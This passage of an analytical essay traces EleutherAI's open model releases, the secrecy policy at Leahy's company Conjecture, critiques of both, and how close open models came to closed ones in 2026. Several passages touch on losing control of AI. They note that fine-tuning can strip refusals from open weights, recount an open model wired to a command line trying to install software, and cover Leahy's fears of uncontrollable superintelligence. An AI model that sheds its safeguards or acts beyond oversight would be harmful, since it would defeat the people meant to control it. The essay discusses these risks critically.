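Critics have focused more on Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the 2023 critique of Conjecture, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's server and recruited much of his first team there. Stability AI raised about $100 million, employed some of EleutherAI's key staff and supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power. Phang and colleagues thanked Stability AI as a supporter. Mostaque said in February 2023 that "Eleuther basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at Stability AI and those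 working on alignment at Conjecture.

The critique concluded that EleutherAI had mostly failed as a safety project and had accelerated capabilities by helping to create this company. Conjecture, where Leahy was by then chief executive, replied that the critics were blaming the wrong people. It said OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were driving the race because they wanted to build superintelligence, and that anyone worried about acceleration should oppose them.

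That reply may be right about the relative size of the contributions, but it doesn't show that EleutherAI's was negligible. The recruitment is a real link, and EleutherAI had also done early work on generating images from text. Phang and colleagues describe how one such tool, VQGAN-CLIP, led to many variants after members shared it publicly. But academics in Munich and researchers at the company Runway developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, and even according to the critique, Stability AI had made few algorithmic advances. Stable Diffusion mainly made image generation available to many more people, so it is a better example of proliferation than of acceleration. It also owed more to the people EleutherAI had brought together than to any language model they had released.

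### Safety research on the models

As EleutherAI had predicted, alignment researchers did use its models. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, studied GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Although hostile, the 2023 critique accepted that EleutherAI's releases had made some valuable safety research possible. One of its examples was a 2022 project on how language models store facts. The researchers found the calculations inside a model that carried a particular fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and altered the weights so that the model gave a different answer. They used GPT-J to test the method at 6 billion parameters, but did much of the work on the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released.

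Later work on the logit lens gives a clearer reason to want more than one open model. This technique shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. It gave sensible results on GPT-2 but often failed on GPT-Neo, so EleutherAI and outside collaborators developed a more reliable version, the tuned lens. A researcher with access only to GPT-2 could easily have thought the original method worked more generally than it did.

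Pythia, a family of 16 models released in 2023, is probably EleutherAI's most useful contribution to interpretability. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, with the text in the same order for models of different sizes, and published 154 snapshots of each. Researchers can use these to see when an ability appears during training and whether it appears at the same point in a larger model. All the Pythia models were smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, so the release added little to what the public could already do. The models were useful because of their snapshots and documented training data rather than their size, which supports EleutherAI's case for openness but weakens the 2021 argument that safety research depended on ever larger public models.

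Phang and colleagues note that many groups building language models adopted the Pile and EleutherAI's standard software for testing such models. Good tests help people find out what a system can do before they release it, but they also help a developer decide which changes to keep. Phang and colleagues also present speed as an advantage of open research, because it lets new ideas build on earlier ones "at an accelerated pace", but critics objected to that acceleration.

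### Open models in 2026

Open models are now much closer to the best closed ones than they were in 2021. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of new open models with earlier scores from closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the best open model,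 GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they understate how far open models are behind the most advanced ones.

The 2026 figures support two of EleutherAI's premises from 2021. Well-funded organisations did build their own large models, and a lead of around six months was a realistic guess. But in 2021 the six months referred to how soon a rich competitor might catch up in private, and the public waited about two years for a free model of GPT-3's size. Today the best closed models are around six months ahead of models that anyone can download.

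EleutherAI deserves little credit or blame for this narrower gap. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon have their own researchers, computing power and commercial reasons for publishing weights, and are working several years after EleutherAI's last attempt to match GPT-3. EleutherAI's example and tools may have encouraged some later companies. But Meta and BigScience said in 2022 that they were releasing their models because a few companies were keeping the technology to themselves, which would have been a reason to publish even without EleutherAI.

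## What Leahy and EleutherAI have said and done since 2022

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture in London in late 2021, before EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Their co-founder was Gabriel Alfour, a software entrepreneur who had worked on the Tezos cryptocurrency. Conjecture was a for-profit company that aimed to do alignment research on a larger scale and, unlike EleutherAI, would keep its models private. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists.

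When Leahy explained the move in the 2022 interview, he described how hard it was to get anything done at EleutherAI, which he compared to herding very clever cats. Openness had little to do with his explanation. Volunteers liked interesting experiments, but fixing bugs and collecting data often didn't get done. This got worse once the pandemic eased and people had social lives again. Around that time Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, offered to help EleutherAI. He donated money to the group, met Leahy for coffee and asked whether he had thought of starting a company. Friedman later invested in Conjecture.

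### Conjecture's secrecy

Asked about the new company, Leahy said it would not publish models by default but might make exceptions, while EleutherAI would keep working in the open. He called the company's policy "a bit of change" from EleutherAI's practice and said the point was to be more deliberate. In his view, a group that has to justify publishing something thinks about the consequences beforehand and has less damage to repair afterwards.

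In the same answer he defended EleutherAI's earlier releases much as he had in 2021, arguing that the danger of large language models came from the knowledge that they were possible. This is consistent with Conjecture's secrecy, because someone who thinks ideas do most of the damage should be more careful with research findings than with the weights of a model already behind the frontier.

Conjecture's infohazard policy, published in July 2022, covered findings as well as models. It distinguished secret and private projects from work that could be made public. It also kept projects separate, so employees might not know the details of a colleague's work or even that it existed. Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. Many people told the company they liked the policy, but by mid-2023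 no other organisation had publicly committed to one like it.

Leahy compared the policy to wearing a seat belt. He expected to publish most of Conjecture's interpretability research eventually. But he thought someone trying to make a model easier to understand might stumble on a change that made it five times more efficient, and no one can take back a published idea. He also said that making a model better at doing what people want almost always makes it more capable. Hobbhahn and Räuker worried about this kind of accidental acceleration.

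Leahy cited DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper as an example of a result that a company might have kept secret. Developers had been making their models larger without training them on enough additional text. DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of Gopher on much more text, using about the same computing power, and it outperformed Gopher. Anyone who read the paper could train a better model with the same hardware. Leahy had heard, apparently second-hand, that DeepMind's safety teams wanted to keep the result secret and met strong resistance from colleagues working on capabilities. He wanted Conjecture's researchers to be able to raise such concerns without risking their standing or promotions.

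Conjecture's secrecy policy made the company hard to assess. In late 2022 it adopted a new research plan called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI that reasons the way people do. Several outsiders asked for a concrete research path, and critics complained that the company was withholding the details they needed to judge it. The policy also gave Leahy a great deal of power, since only he could see all of the work.

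### Leahy's verdict on GPT-J

In the 2022 interview, Leahy said that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake" but that he did not think it was. He added that he was not ideologically committed to the decision and that people who disagreed with him were not being unreasonable.

Leahy gave several reasons for still thinking it had been right. David Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J in research on how models store facts, which he considered excellent, and Redwood Research had used the GPT-Neo models. The practical knowledge he had gained from building models had also helped him set up Conjecture, though he could have gained it without releasing them.

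Leahy also strongly disagreed with other open-source groups that believed in releasing everything, some of which had split off from EleutherAI. He thought that what they were making was not a good idea. He said EleutherAI had always decided case by case what to release, and cited as evidence the two advances in capabilities that it had kept secret, one of them chain-of-thought prompting. He believed he had shown an early draft about that technique to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and suggested that Yudkowsky might be able to confirm it.

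After he stopped running EleutherAI, Leahy repeated the point to a writer who had described Conjecture as a change in his beliefs, saying it was "not a deep shift", as he had said "many, many times before". He said that EleutherAI under his leadership had held that some things should be public in some situations, including language models of the size and strength it released. According to Leahy, it had never released models or capabilities that would advance the frontier, and it had delayed or withheld several discoveries. He said Conjecture was stricter and could protect secrets in ways that a volunteer group could not. The writer removed the claim that Leahy's beliefs had changed.

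The record mostly supports Leahy. EleutherAI had said in June 2021, before Conjecture existed, that it would not release a vastly larger model. But his claim about the frontier covers only models and capabilities, not the Pile, which AI21 Labs used to train a model slightly larger than GPT-3. EleutherAI could therefore supply developers at the frontier while staying well behind it.

### The 2023 critique

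In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. Much of it concerned the quality of the company's research, but they also complained that Leahy had changed his position on releasing language models more than once. In 2019 he planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 but then held it back. In 2021 he argued for releasing much stronger models. In 2022 he adopted a policy more restrictive than the critics would have recommended. They warned that Leahy, or a majority of the company's owners, could cancel that policy whenever commercial pressure made it inconvenient.

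The critics faulted EleutherAI for not even trying a compromise, such as giving vetted researchers early access. They did not say that its models had been too dangerous to release. They found Leahy's arguments plausible and considered the question unsettled, although they were sure that sufficiently capable models should stay closed.

They judged that EleutherAI had mostly failed as a safety project, partly because of what it published. Most of its research under Leahy was about capabilities, they wrote, and its alignment research was of mixed quality. They suspected that the need to please sponsors, who wanted good models and cared little about safety, had held the safety work back. They had no direct evidence of this, but the tuned lens and Pythia both came out after Leahy had moved to Conjecture, which fits their broader complaint.

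Some readers objected to the charge of inconsistency. One wrote that changing your mind in light of new evidence is good, and that attacking Leahy's character for it would discourage others from doing so in public. The critics replied that he had gone from one extreme to the other "without any substantial new evidence" and with little public explanation. They suggested that he might express his views more strongly than he held them. They also raised a more cynical possibility, that he had championed openness while EleutherAI rewarded it and secrecy once he worked with more cautious people. Another reader answered that organisations often change course without warning, as OpenAI had when it stopped publishing its models.

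The critics overstated the contrast between EleutherAI and Conjecture. EleutherAI under Leahy did not believe in publishing everything, and he had explained Conjecture's policy in public at least twice. The critics' cynical explanation doesn't fit the funding very well either, because Friedman supported both EleutherAI, which gave its models away, and Conjecture, which kept its own private.

Leahy's reversal between 2019 and 2021 is harder to defend. He had withheld his GPT-2 replica on the principle that researchers should wait when a colleague raises a safety concern. Two years later, people raised safety concerns about a much better model, and EleutherAI published it. The group had considered the objections and disagreed. But Leahy had also disagreed in 2019, and his reason for waiting was meant to apply even to researchers who were not convinced.

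Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They did object that the critics had described releasing "small open source models (pre-Chinchilla)" as rash, when its costs and benefits were a difficult question and the critics themselves admitted that Leahy's arguments were plausible. The critics then reworded that passage.

Conjecture's term "pre-Chinchilla" suggests a defence that the company did not spell out. In 2021 people often judged a model's power by its number of parameters, so models with 6 or 20 billion looked safely behind GPT-3. DeepMind then showed with Chinchilla that a smaller model could beat a much larger one if trained on enough text. A release that was reasonable before that result might be unwise after it.

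This works fairly well as a defence of publishing weights, because the Chinchilla result did not improve the copies of GPT-J that people had already downloaded. It is less convincing for the training code and the Pile, because both became more useful once developers knew how to get more from a small model, and EleutherAI could not withdraw them. People could also have predicted that someone would find a better way to train models, even if nobody could have said in 2021 what it would be.

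### Leahy on open models since 2023

By 2023 Leahy was warning about open release in much stronger terms. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In June he discussed the risk of extinction on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He rejected the common reassurance that people could switch off a dangerous AI, saying that hobbyists all over the world were running open models on their own hardware.

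Leahy was most worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He expected that the first AGI people could control at all would do whatever its user asked, including harmful things, and would be safe only if the user followed a long list of precautions. If it were released openly, others would remove the precautions and "everyone dies". He wanted any developer of such a system to guard it like a state secret, and he begged researchers to stop publishing work that could show others how to build one.

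Leahy also told Clearer Thinking about a man who had come into "our Discord server" years earlier after connecting a downloaded open language model to his computer's command line. The model was trying to install software, which Leahy found both funny and alarming. The story shows that he knew early on what people might do with open weights. He did not say which model the man had used, so it is not evidence about GPT-J in particular.

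These warnings are compatible with Leahy's defence of GPT-J, since he had never argued that AGI should be open and GPT-J was nowhere near AGI. They are harder to reconcile with his place on the board of the new EleutherAI institute in 2023, the year it published Pythia. He could have consistently supported releasing such small models, but it was an odd role for somebody urging everyone to stop publishing.

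In 2022 Leahy cited interpretability research, one of the main benefits he claimed for open models, as a reason to think that releasing GPT-J was right. He later argued in a talk at MIT that there were serious barriers to interpretability making advanced AI safer, and that by default it would probably be dangerous on balance. If that research usually does more harm than good, the case for the release is considerably weaker. His argument also applies to interpretability research on closed models.

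In 2024 Leahy and four colleagues published *The Compendium*, which collected their arguments about the race to build AGI and how to avoid a catastrophe. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he would become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. He uses that term to mean AI that acts without human oversight and is more competent than all of humanity combined.

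Leahy described this path in *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), an interview with the German channel Everlast AI. The interview must be from 2026 despite its listed date, because he discusses the model Claude Fable and the closure of his company. He said he had worked on GPT-2 to learn how to make such systems safer, but soon realised that the people he worked with in open source were not fundamentally interested in safety, so he left to found a company. He eventually closed it because there was too little money for safety research.

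This comes closer to regret than anything he said in 2022, though it is about the people and not the models. It is also hard to reconcile with his statements that year that alignment had high status at EleutherAI and that several professors had started to take it seriously there. He did not single out EleutherAI in the later interview, so he may have meant the wider open-source movement. But if he meant EleutherAI, he was casting doubt on its strongest defence, that it brought machine-learning researchers into alignment.

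Leahy's main demand is now a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, whether or not the developer intends to publish it. He leads briefings for ControlAI, which reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Ashby (2026) reports in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* that Leahy argues superintelligence would be an adversary, not a weapon, and would destroy whichever country built it. On this view, it matters little whether a volunteer group or a rich company builds it first.

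A ban on new development would not recall the models that already exist. When Everlast AI's interviewer asked about a pause in which today's capabilities kept getting cheaper, Leahy put the chance that it was already too late at about 10% to 20%. He thought that making the best current models somewhat larger and cheaper might be enough for humanity to lose control. He now thinks proliferation could be catastrophic even without further advances at the frontier. In 2021 EleutherAI argued almost the opposite about GPT-3, that the decisive harm had already been done and wider access would add little. The two views are compatible because the models are so different, but the earlier argument does not support releasing the strongest models of 2026.

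### EleutherAI after Leahy

According to EleutherAI, groups of its researchers left to start three organisations, including Conjecture. Those who remained turned the volunteer group into an institute. In a retrospective, *The View from 30,000 Feet*, they announced that Biderman would run it with two other members, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. They planned to do more work on interpretability and alignment, which they described as their original reason for wanting the models.

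That description supports EleutherAI's claim that research had been the purpose all along. It also supports part of the critics' case, because the group had spent more than two years producing models before it could concentrate on the work meant to justify them. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute $2.6 million for interpretability research. The grant suggests that a major safety funder saw value in the new programme, but it was not an endorsement of the earlier releases.

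The institute's public case for openness relies less on timing than Leahy's did in 2021. EleutherAI argues that a handful of companies building AI for profit should not decide its future alone, and that independent researchers must be able to study powerful models as companies deploy them. Biderman's complaint to the Senate about companies suspending researchers' accounts is part of this argument.

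Leahy's argument depended on GPT-3 already existing and having turned out to be fairly harmless, so it stopped applying as models grew stronger. An argument about who should decide still applies however strong models become. More powerful models give outsiders a better reason to want access but also make releasing the weights more dangerous, and the institute's principle doesn't settle how to weigh the two.

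EleutherAI has also continued to publish materials for building models. In June 2025 it announced the Common Pile, a new collection of training text. Cottier had advised developers to stop releasing large datasets.

Some of EleutherAI's recent research does respond to the fear of proliferation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is about making open models safer by filtering dangerous knowledge out of their training text. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and the knowledge is still there. If the developer removes the dangerous material before training, the model has much less to reveal. This safeguard is meant to work even after the developer has lost control of the weights.

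Filtering should most hinder people who lack both expertise and money, who are also the ones who gain most from free weights. A person who already has the filtered information could try to fine-tune the model on it or paste it into a prompt, but someone with that much access to dangerous knowledge needs the model less.

Filtering also works better against some kinds of harm than others. A developer may be able to identify and remove technical documents about making a weapon. But WormGPT's seller was offering a much more ordinary ability, writing persuasive emails, which nobody can filter out of a language model without ruining it.
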